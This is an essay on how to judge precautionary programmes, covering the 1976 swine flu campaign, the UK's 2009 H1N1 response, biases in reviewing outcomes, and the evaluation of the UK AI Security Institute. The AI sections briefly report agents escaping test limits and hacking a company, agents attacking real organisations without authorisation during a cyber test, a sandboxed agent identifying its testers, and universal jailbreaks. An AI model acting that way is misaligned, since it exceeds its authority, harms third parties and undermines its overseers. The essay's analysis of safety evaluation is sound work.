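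Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised how officials had made the decision. One adviser, Stallones, explained the decision's logic to them with a table of four cases: a pandemic or none, with or without a programme. In the table, public health suffered avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme. A programme without a pandemic counted as harmless, which ignored side effects, lawsuits and damage to the CDC's reputation. Yet nearly every expert Sencer heard from thought this case was the most likely.

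### No point at which to stop

In June 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that the health department set key points for formally re-evaluating any programme based on very limited scientific data. Sencer replied that officials had done this three times: in June after the first vaccine trials, in July when the president pressed Congress to act, and in December when they suspended the campaign.

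Neustadt and Fineberg thought meetings were not enough. The only reason Ford had given publicly for the programme was that a pandemic might come. By the summer no new outbreak had appeared, but his advisers could still tell him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, so he had no grounds for changing course. Officials had never written down the plan's other assumptions, such as that one dose per person would be enough, that state health departments could do the job, and that no new liability law was needed. Several of these soon proved wrong, and a written list would have made that obvious.

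The book recommends asking officials what evidence, about which things and by when, would make them change course, and to what. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had put this question to Sencer. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred explicit probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. But they found that the doctors involved thought it unprofessional to give any, so they offered Alexander's question as the next best option.

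They also argued that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine quickly to have it ready for the autumn, but health workers did not have to start injecting it on a fixed date. The government could have stored the vaccine and begun mass vaccination only after a second outbreak of a stated size. This would have preserved most of the option value while putting almost nobody at risk of side effects.

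Waiting for such a trigger delays vaccination. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. In 2009, however, another new influenza virus reached 74 countries within seven weeks of the first international alert. With a virus that fast, a two-month delay could have led to many deaths. The stockpile was still the better choice in 1976 if officials thought a pandemic unlikely, but they could not show that without stating a probability.

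The book's evidence on trust is informed opinion, not measurement. A television network's science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that journalists had seen the CDC as almost the last federal agency above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". The reviewers expected critics to accuse the CDC of raising another false alarm the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. They found it remarkable that nobody in charge seemed to have considered this danger before risking the agency's reputation on the campaign.

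The next federal proposal, against Russian flu, was much more modest, covering limited groups such as people over 65. Neustadt and Fineberg approved but suspected its modesty was partly accidental, because the government still had no general policy on who would pay if a vaccine injured people.

### Britain and the 2009 pandemic

By 2009 Britain had spent years preparing for an influenza pandemic. Three had occurred in the 20th century, and the first public National Risk Register, published in 2008, had ranked another as the country's top risk. The government had signed contracts with two manufacturers, GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter, for up to 132 million doses of vaccine, enough for two per person. The contracts would take effect when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic.

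The first reports of a new H1N1 virus were alarming. By 27 April Mexico had reported 149 deaths among 878 cases, although laboratories had linked only 18 of the deaths to the virus. British cases soon looked milder. By 19 May the government's scientists thought the fatality rate was near the bottom of a range from 0.2% to 1.4%. Even a rate of 0.2% would mean 36,000 deaths if 30% of 60 million people caught the virus.

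Ministers decided on 11 May to buy vaccine for 45% of the population without waiting for the WHO to declare a pandemic. Three days later the health secretary told Parliament that the government intended to cover everyone. The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, and ministers then confirmed the larger order.

*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) puts the total cost at £1.24 billion, with £655 million spent on preparing and £587 million on responding. The response figure leaves out some costs in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 800,000 people fell ill, according to Williams (2010), and by 18 March 2010 doctors had recorded 457 deaths. The public had earlier got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths.

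That number was a planning figure, which officials called a "reasonable worst case". They had reached it by choosing a bad but plausible value for every uncertain quantity at once, such as how many people would fall ill and how many of them would die. If three independent quantities each have a 10% chance of being that bad, there is a 0.1% chance that all three will be. Hine heard general agreement that the name was unhelpful.

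### Three reviews of the same pandemic

Deirdre Hine, who led an independent review at the request of Britain's four health ministers, called the response "proportionate and effective". She accepted that nobody could know how many deaths it had prevented. She argued that ministers had been buying insurance against a severe virus, at a low price compared with what such a virus would have cost.

The government's business case valued a life saved at £1.6 million. At that rate, the £587 million response would have had to prevent about 370 deaths to pay for itself, ignoring the savings from fewer illnesses. It may not have done so in a pandemic this mild. But if it could have halved the deaths in a pandemic that would otherwise have killed 65,000 people, the lives saved would have been worth £52 billion. The response would then have broken even if the chance of such a pandemic was just over 1%,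 and in May 2009 it was hard to argue that the chance was lower.

Hine was more critical of how ministers reached the decision. They chose to cover the whole population before officials had set out all the options. The expert advice on how many people to vaccinate dated from 2007 and concerned a stockpile against bird flu. Nobody had asked the government's behavioural scientists how many people would accept the vaccine.

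The contracts also made it expensive to change course. In October, trials showed that one dose was enough, which roughly halved the amount Britain needed. Baxter had agreed to a break clause that let the government cancel deliveries, but GlaxoSmithKline had refused one. The government had ordered 90 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline, and in April 2010 they agreed to reduce the order to just under 35 million. Hine recommended more flexible contracts. Like Neustadt and Fineberg, she thought officials should be able to scale back a precaution if they learned that they needed less of it.

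Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, was far harsher in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), his report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national politicians from 47 countries. He accused the WHO and European governments of wasting large sums, frightening people without good reason and distorting the priorities of health services. He was particularly troubled that the WHO would not name the members of its Emergency Committee or publish their financial interests, since drug companies stood to gain from the declaration of a pandemic. The assembly adopted a resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), by 60 votes to one with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010).

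Flynn also noted a claim that the WHO could not have declared a pandemic so early if it had not removed severity from its description of one in the spring of 2009. The WHO denied changing the definition, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). Fineberg, who had co-written the review of the 1976 campaign, chaired the WHO's own review committee, which examined the dispute.

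That committee found that the WHO had performed well in many ways but had some shortcomings, and found no evidence of malfeasance. Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response* also reports the committee's warning that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The final report, in the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), went to member states in May 2011.

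| Review | Who asked for it | What it mainly examined | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hine | UK health ministers | Whether British decisions were reasonable given what ministers knew | Proportionate and effective |
| WHO review committee | WHO | How the WHO and international health rules had worked | Good in many ways, with shortcomings; no evidence of malfeasance |
| Flynn | Council of Europe assembly | Whether health authorities had been open and proportionate | Wasted money, unjustified fear and too much secrecy |

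### Why the reviewers disagreed

Much of the disagreement between Hine and Flynn comes from their different standards. Hine was instructed to judge decisions by the information available at the time, and she tried to do so. Flynn gave more weight to how the pandemic had turned out, describing the responses as excessive for an influenza "of moderate severity". Hine has the better argument about the vaccine order in May and June, because ministers could not have known how mild the virus would prove.

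Flynn's case is stronger on what happened later. He complained that the WHO had been slow to revise its assessment even when the evidence showed that it had overrated the danger. A decision that is reasonable in May can be unreasonable by September, and a review that concentrates on the first decision may miss a failure to reconsider it. Britain partly reconsidered in January 2010, when its vaccine advisers recommended against extending the programme to more groups of healthy people because cases had fallen and a third wave looked unlikely.

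The findings on industry influence can both be true. The WHO's committee said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, while Flynn said that secrecy had made people suspect it. An organisation that hides its advisers' interests will struggle to convince outsiders that it acted properly, even if it did.

All three reviews were also possibly biased. Ministers commissioned a review of their own response, the WHO commissioned a review of itself, and Flynn's inquiry began with a motion titled "Faked pandemics". This doesn't prove any of the verdicts wrong, but someone who read only one of the reviews would have thought the matter more settled than it was.

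Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed the WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans", according to Inside Story. This explanation requires neither good judgement nor corruption, and it fits the design of Britain's contracts. Reaching the WHO's top alert level was enough to trigger the purchase of vaccine, even though that level measured how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. Hine also found that British plans followed the WHO's alert levels too closely, and she recommended more flexible triggers based on evidence.

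### The antiviral stockpile

Britain also bought antiviral drugs, which treat people who already have influenza. In 2007 it planned to hold enough for half the population. In April 2009, two days after the first British cases, the prime minister announced an increase from 33.5 million courses to 50 million, enough for 80%. Hine found no clear audit trail for the 80% figure, so no reviewer could establish whether it was a sensible choice.

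England's National Pandemic Flu Service, which assessed patients online and by telephone, distributed 1.1 million courses of antiviral drugs. Scientific advisers had narrowly favoured giving the drugs only to people at high risk, but England offered them to everyone with symptoms because the service's interim system could not yet identify high-risk patients.

Unused antivirals are not necessarily wasted, because the government can keep them for the next pandemic until they expire. But they have to work and be stored properly. In 2013 the National Audit Office reported that the Department of Health had spent £424 million on the antiviral Tamiflu and had written off £74 million of it because of poor record-keeping. Scientists still disagreed about whether the drug prevented serious complications and deaths. The insurance argument doesn't address either problem. The risk of a severe pandemic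 justifies a stockpile only if the drugs would save lives.

### Trust and uptake

Flynn predicted that confidence in health authorities would "plummet", with potentially disastrous results in the next pandemic. But vaccine uptake among England's health workers rose, at least at first, from about 123,000 doses of the ordinary influenza vaccine in the winter of 2008/09 to more than 400,000 doses of the pandemic vaccine a year later. In the north-east, the share of health and social care workers who had the vaccine rose from 11.2% to 40.7%.

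Those numbers are weak evidence about trust. Uptake was highest where managers supported the programme and made vaccination easy, for example by taking trolleys of vaccine around the wards. Hine also heard that some health professionals had privately advised friends, relatives and even patients against being vaccinated. Most importantly, the figures date from the pandemic, before the critical reviews appeared, so they can't show whether the same workers would respond as readily to another alarm.

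The United States could draw on its own experience in 1976. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, found that the government's messages, the media's reporting and the public's beliefs about the vaccine's safety did not match, despite careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons. Knowing that a false alarm can damage trust is evidently not enough to prevent that damage. Research on repeated false alarms provides more direct tests of this effect than any of these reviews.

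### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The year 2000 problem had a deadline. Companies could spread the repairs over several years, but nobody could ask for another $100 billion in 2005 to fix it. An AI safety programme has no deadline, so a government has to decide each year whether to continue it. Alexander's question therefore matters more for AI than it did for the year 2000 repairs, which would have ended regardless of what officials had written down.

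Engineers also understood the computer fault exactly and could reproduce it by changing a clock. An AI developer can test whether a model has a dangerous skill, but a model that detects the test may behave differently in use. A corrected date stays correct, whereas people who want to misuse an AI model will look for ways round each new safeguard, so its developer can't work through a list of faults until none are left.

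The comparison is closer for AI systems inside banks, telephone networks and other infrastructure. Loeb argues that the year 2000 problem shows how societies come to depend on systems that few people notice, though it cannot show whether AI will end the world. Much as in 1999, an electricity company could list the systems it relies on, question its suppliers and practise working without those systems. These measures would be useful even if only ordinary failures occurred.

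Influenza is a better comparison for a danger with no fixed date, and officials know how often pandemics happen. Three in a century suggests a chance of about 3% a year, or roughly one in four over a decade. Past pandemics are a much poorer guide to severity. The 1918 pandemic killed between 20 million and 40 million people, while those of 1957 and 1968 together killed between 1 million and 4 million. Officials in 1976 and 2009 therefore had a fair idea of how likely a pandemic was but very little idea of how bad it would be. For an AI catastrophe, officials have no past cases from which to estimate either likelihood or severity.

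Influenza also produces evidence quickly once it spreads. Within nine months of the first British cases in 2009, doctors had counted the deaths, trials had shown that half the dose was enough, and advisers could recommend limiting the vaccination programme. A safeguard against a model that might deceive its testers could run for much longer without producing comparable evidence.

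## Judging a programme when the harm did not come

Unlike reviewers of the 2009 pandemic, who could count cases, deaths and doses, reviewers of an AI safety programme may have little to examine except a few years without a catastrophe, and those years are weaker evidence than they seem.

### What quiet years show

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a hazard is real. A real one strikes with a probability of 5% a year, and an imaginary one never strikes. Five years then pass without harm. A real hazard would stay quiet for that long with a probability of 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the quiet is not much of a surprise either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the hazard is real:

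(0.20 × 0.77) / (0.20 × 0.77 + 0.80) = 0.16

Officials who started at 20% should therefore still be at about 16%. It would take 16 quiet years to bring them down to 10%.

The more a programme reduces a risk, the less a period without harm shows about whether the hazard is real. Suppose a programme ran throughout those five years and cut the yearly probability of harm from 5% to 1%. A real hazard would then have a 95% chance of causing no harm in that time, so the officials' belief that the hazard is real should fall only to about 19%. It would take 81 years without harm for their belief to fall to 10%.

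Supporters of the programme can't conclude much from the absence of harm either. Suppose someone knows the hazard is real and thinks the programme is equally likely to cut the risk to 1% or to do nothing. Five years without harm should raise their confidence in the programme from 50% to 55%. If they were only 20% sure that the hazard is real, it should rise to just 51%.

Frequent events are much more informative. Suppose a real hazard also caused a visible minor failure in half of all years, and an imaginary one caused none. Five years without a minor failure would then cut the officials' belief that the hazard is real from 20% to less than 1%. This reasoning helps only with dangers that give such warnings, and experts disagree about whether loss of control over AI is one of them.

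### How the outcome colours the verdict

People who know how something turned out tend to think that outcome was always likely. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, which Fischhoff demonstrated in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. He had students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814, and estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group got only the account. Four other groups also got a sentence stating which outcome had occurred, and the sentence was false for three of those groups.

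Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had been told of an outcome gave it a higher average probability than students who hadn't. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was for a British victory, from 33.8% to 57.2%. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the caution British officers had learned after early defeats. In a second experiment, students who knew the outcome tried to answer as if they didn't, but still overestimated what they would have known.

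Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success, a 2021 study with 890 participants.

If the effect applies to policy reviews, even a small shift in the estimated probability could matter for a rare danger. The safety programme in the earlier example broke even at a probability of 1.7%. If officials had good reason to put the chance at 4%, but a reviewer who has seen nothing happen thinks it was always 1%, the reviewer will judge a sound decision to be a waste of money.

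Outcome bias is a separate error, because it affects people even when they know what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 American students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when told the man had survived and −0.05 when told he had died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 higher.

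In the wider series of experiments, participants who were asked whether outcomes should count said they shouldn't, but outcomes still affected their judgments. A replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), avoided a weakness of the original experiment, in which each student rated both versions of a case and could remember the earlier answer.

Baron and Hershey also found that people judged a gamble more favourably when they learned that the alternative had turned out badly. A precaution seldom gets this credit, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

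Near misses can mislead people too. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. In one version, only luck kept a problem from ruining the mission. People rated that manager much like one whose mission had gone smoothly, and higher than one whose mission had failed. In another task, people who knew of earlier near misses took more risk than people who didn't. They seem to have treated those near misses as evidence of safety.

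### Evidence other than the absence of harm

Reviewers can limit both biases if officials write down their reasons before they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, since bad results are more common after bad decisions. Reviewers who have a written record of the estimated odds no longer have that reason to rely on the outcome. They can use the record to judge whether the decision was sound, but not whether the programme worked. Officials who need money from a finance ministry also have a reason to write down a high probability of harm.

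Comparing protected cases with less protected ones can show whether a programme worked, if the cases are similar and don't affect each other. Cases did affect each other in the year 2000 repairs, and they do in AI testing, because a developer that fixes a model after a British test usually fixes it for users everywhere.

There are also too few models for a comparison of tested and untested ones to be reliable. Suppose a frontier model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident and outside testing halves it. On average, 30 untested models would cause 0.6 incidents and 30 tested ones would cause 0.3. There is a 40% chance that neither group would cause any, so the comparison would often find no difference even though testing had halved the risk.

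DSIT (2025) described the same problem in its evaluation strategy, where it found counterfactuals hard to establish because samples are often small and money goes to the proposals most likely to succeed. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its programmes to support outside work had attracted thousands of proposals. AISI could establish a counterfactual for its research grants by comparing the projects that only just won funding with those that only just missed it. This would show whether the grants produce more good research, but not whether the research makes a catastrophe less likely.

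Near misses are frequent enough to count, but counting them depends on people reporting them. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. Two months later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

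A programme that gets better at detecting near misses will find more of them, which can make it look as if it is failing. The survey of harmful online content that DSIT uses as an indicator has a similar problem. The share of adults reporting such content rose from 63% in 2022 to 66% in 2025, but DSIT notes that the survey had added new categories of content over time. Reviewers need a fixed definition of what they are counting and a rate, such as near misses per thousand tests.

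The most direct evidence comes from attacking a safeguard to see how long it holds. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold from one generation of models to the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the protections of every system they tested. Having to work a few hours longer might stop a casual attacker, but a state could keep trying for weeks.

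Attackers' methods also improve. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Some models can also tell a good deal about who is testing them. When AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), the agent identified the organisation running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed some of AISI's research activities.

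Another method is to score forecasts after the results are known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year. In a year without one, an official who forecasts 5% scores 0.0025 and a critic who forecasts 1% scores 0.0001. The critic is wrong but will have the better score in the 77% of five-year periods that pass without a catastrophe.

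Forecasters should therefore predict things that happen often, such as when a model will complete a particular task. In December 2025 AISI reported that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. Extending that trend would have implied tasks 2.8 times as long a year later. In 2026 AISI found that the doubling had sped up and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The government had stressed that AISI's figures were not a prediction, so it would be unfair to fault AISI for the difference. If AISI published explicit forecasts, reviewers could see how well it understands AI progress, although it might predict abilities accurately and still misjudge how much harm they would do.

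The last method is to check whether the programme's findings changed anyone's decisions. For each finding, a reviewer would establish what the developer or minister had planned, what they did afterwards, and why. A change doesn't prove that the programme helped, because the developer might have found the same flaw a week later. Some useful findings also change nothing, since a finding that a model is safe enough gives no reason to move its release date. But reviewers can make this check within months, without waiting for a catastrophe, which makes it one of the most practical ways to judge a testing body.

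### What AISI's outputs show

AISI had existed for about two years when Beaumont listed ten achievements for 2025. Most of them describe AISI's work, not whether that work reduced danger.

| Output | What it shows | What would show reduced risk |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 models tested | Activity | Changes that developers made because of the tests |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | Better knowledge of what models can do | A decision that someone made differently after reading it |
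| Dozens of weaknesses found with OpenAI and Anthropic | A probable reduction in risk | A second attack that fails after the fix |
| Longer time needed to find a universal jailbreak | Stronger safeguards, whoever caused the improvement | Evidence that developers would have done less without AISI |
| Exercises with national security officials | Activity | A faster or better response in a later exercise |
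| Free testing tools and research grants | Activity, and some influence on other researchers | A safeguard in use that depends on the tools or research |

AISI's best evidence is the weaknesses it reports to developers. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, said in a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express that companies try to fix the problems and report back. To estimate risk from these findings, a reviewer would need to know how many fixes survived a second attack and how many flaws the companies would soon have found themselves.

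AISI and the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents across several sectors, but this total can't show that their exercise did more good than the one that found dozens. The total depends on how many attacks people tried and whether similar successes were counted separately.

The count of models tested is weaker still. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30. Beaumont in December and DSIT's annual report in July 2026 gave the same rounded figure, so it can't show whether testing was speeding up or slowing down. Outsiders can't work out what share of frontier models AISI tests, because Narayan declined in January 2026 to give a running commentary on which ones it could examine. That share matters because developers can decline to submit models, as Anthropic did with its latest in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts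 UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new body the job of finding out what each new model could do, and ministers meant to base regulation on the answers. By that standard, the Trends Report is a result in itself. AISI also published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos just six days after the company announced the model in April 2026, and security experts cited them widely. But such findings protect people only if someone acts on them, and AISI has no power to make a developer do so.

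Comparing the danger before and after AISI's creation would not show whether AISI had reduced it, because AI models have improved so quickly. Their success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. The danger could have grown even if AISI had kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. The comparison could also overstate AISI's effect by including safeguards that developers would have built anyway.

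A reviewer might learn more by comparing companies, since AISI found that protection varies between them. If safeguards improved faster at the companies that worked closely with AISI, that would be some evidence that AISI's work helped. It would not be conclusive, because companies that invite outside testers are probably more careful already.

AISI's testing has also created risks. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack through the software supply chain, and changed the security of its tests. A fair assessment of AISI would weigh its benefits against the expected harm from such accidents. The disclosure was useful because it let other testing bodies learn from the failure.

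### Who has evaluated AISI

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether AISI reduces risk. DSIT commissioned an evaluation of AISI's first two years, including how well the organisation had matured and its initial effect on AI safety worldwide. Findings were due by early 2026, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that they had been published. Ministers abolished DSIT in July, which may have made publication less likely but can't explain the delay before then.

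DSIT's own strategy set a higher standard. In it, DSIT promised to publish evaluations promptly and to require programmes with budgets above £40 million to have an evaluation steering group, which was meant to provide outside challenge. DSIT also expected evaluation to take roughly 1% to 10% of a programme's budget, though less for expensive programmes. For AISI, 1% would have been £660,000 in 2025/26. A separate contract, listed in Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*, was worth about £64,000. Such a review could improve AISI's work, but it wouldn't show what difference the work had made.

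In its last annual report, DSIT wrote that its principal risks had not materialised during the year and that this largely reflected "the effective application of mitigations and governance". Officials had rated one of those risks, long outages of public services, as "very likely", so a year without one suggests that the precautions worked or that the rating was too high. But they had rated the unplanned exit of a research-intensive university as only "possible", so a year without one is little evidence of either. Advanced AI was not named in any of the ten risks on the register at the end of the year.

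The National Audit Office examines whether public spending gives value for money. It has published such studies of DSIT's research infrastructure and of research grants, but its *Science and innovation* page listed no finished or ongoing study of AISI in late November 2026. Its *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) is a factual overview of the department and does not assess its programmes.

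Parliament has asked questions about AISI but does not seem to have evaluated it. The Business and Trade Committee requested a meeting with the institute in July 2026. The committee's chair complained that AISI took almost two months to respond and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Onwurah wrote to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient, a question more for ministers than for AISI.

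An evaluation could be useful without settling how likely a catastrophe is. Evaluators could randomly choose 50 of the weaknesses AISI had reported, attack the repaired safeguards again, and check the developers' records to see which weaknesses the companies already knew about. If 30 repairs held, and the companies had been unaware of 20 of those 30 weaknesses, AISI could reasonably claim that it helped fix about 40% of the weaknesses it reported sooner than the companies would have done alone. That figure wouldn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but it would be far more informative than the number of models tested.

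### Review dates and expiry clauses

An evaluation has more influence if someone has to make a decision soon after it appears. A review date requires officials to reconsider a programme by a set date, but the programme continues if they do nothing. Under an expiry clause, also called a sunset clause, the programme ends unless the legislature renews it. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 combined the two. Most of its provisions expired after two years, and until then MPs voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones.

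Neither arrangement works well if the absence of harm is the test for renewal. Take the programme that cuts a yearly risk from 5% to 1%. A rule to close it after five years without harm would close it 95% of the time if the hazard were real and 100% of the time if it were not, so it would barely distinguish a vital programme from a useless one. Legislators should specify in advance what evidence they will want, such as the results of attacks on safeguards or a list of decisions the programme changed.

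The choice between an expiry clause and a review date depends on what would happen if the programme lapsed by mistake. An expiry clause suits a filter or a temporary restriction, which burdens people every day and can be restored fairly quickly by a developer or regulator. It is riskier for a testing institute, whose staff might start to leave well before the renewal vote and would be hard to replace. A review date is safer for an institute, although officials can turn a review into a formality if no decision depends on its findings.

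AISI's planned funding runs only to the spring of 2030, which makes that a natural date for reviewing the programme. An evaluation would have to appear by about the end of 2028 to influence what happens after the funding ends, so officials need to start collecting evidence now.

A review also needs a reviewer who is both informed and independent, and AISI's secrecy makes one hard to find. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. An outsider without access could judge only what AISI chose to publish, while an official in AISI's own department would share its interest in a favourable result.

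Britain dealt with a similar problem in its terrorism laws by appointing an independent reviewer, a lawyer from outside government who can see secret material and whose reports ministers must put before Parliament. A reviewer of AISI would need the same access and the same guarantee that reports reach Parliament, along with technical staff who could repeat some of AISI's tests. A fixed, non-renewable term would help, because a reviewer who hopes for reappointment has a reason to soften criticism.

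### Auditors for six American companies

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know exactly what the standards will require. A company could hire a firm that is good at checking paperwork and then find that it needs people who can attack a model.

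An audit of internal controls is also narrower than an evaluation. An auditor can confirm that a company runs the filters it promised, records its near misses and limits access to its models' weights. A company could pass all three checks with filters that stop almost nobody. Audits would provide better evidence about risk if the standards required auditors to attack the safeguards and report how long they held.

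The value of these audits will depend largely on whether a company can dismiss an auditor who criticises it, and on how much of each audit the public can read. METR's published assessment of Anthropic, for instance, left out most of its best evidence. By September 2026 the Trump administration had also declined to publish its AI security framework, and Semafor reported that prominent groups on the left and right had jointly asked for its release. If the January standards also stay private, the public may learn that a company passed its audit but not what the audit required.

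## Whether voters reward prevention

Voters also judge precautions, usually without reading an evaluation. If they reward politicians for helping after a disaster but not for preventing one, governments have a reason to underfund prevention even when the economic case for it is strong. Most of the evidence comes from floods, storms and other natural disasters in the United States.

### Relief wins votes, preparedness doesn't

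Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county. It divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and training for firefighters.

Some counties flood more often than others, and some nearly always vote for the same party. Healy and Malhotra therefore looked at how each county's vote changed as its disaster spending changed, after removing the national swing at each election. They also controlled for recent disaster damage and how the president's party had done there at the previous election.

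When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The margin of error allows for a small reward, but one less than a fifth as large as the reward for relief.

| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending a year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
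| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Increase | None detected |
| Effect on later disaster damage | None detected | Decrease |

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why prevention spending wins no votes. A flood wall can take years to build, so voters might credit the wrong president, but projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes either. Large projects did no better than small ones. Relief payments to individuals did win votes, but relief money for shared work such as clearing debris did not.

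That might explain the whole pattern, since almost all preparedness spending pays for shared protection. Only 0.4% of it went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such payments. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had never heard of the preparedness projects.

### How $1 of preparedness becomes $15

Healy and Malhotra's best-known figure is that $1 of preparedness is worth about $15 in avoided damage. They reached it in four steps:

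1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced disaster damage in the following cycle by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the 1% increase avoided about $49.4 million of it.
3. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the 1% increase cost $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage for each dollar, in one cycle.
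4. Flood defences keep working after that but gradually wear out. With 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, the benefit in each cycle is worth about 68% of the benefit in the cycle before. Discounting the first benefit in the same way gives $5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 and so on, which adds up to about $15.

The $15 figure is an average over projects the government chose to fund. If officials picked the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less. But the figure includes only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved.

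The estimate is also much less precise than it sounds. Repeating the calculation across the 95% margin of error in step 1 gives a range of about $3 to $27. Even $3 for every $1 spent is a good return, so the case for more preparedness doesn't depend on the exact number.

Over three years before the 2000 election, the government spent $34.50 a person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra calculated that another $1 a person for preparedness, or $291 million in all, would have left the country about $4 billion better off. They concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Malhotra later applied the same argument to pandemics in an article for Good Authority, a political science site.

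California's experience suggests that voters' interest in prevention can grow, at least for a while. The state's flood experts warned of a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure also passed easily in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not directly protect it.

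Interest in flood protection seems to have faded quickly in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The later question allowed only one priority instead of two, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't account for all of it.

Publicity may also encourage voters to reward prevention. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

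### What people say when asked

Election results show what voters reward, which may differ from what they want. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median answer was 48% for preparedness. That is far above its actual share of federal spending between 1985 and 2010, when, by Bechtel and Mannino's count, the government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness. However, someone with no opinion might also choose an even split.

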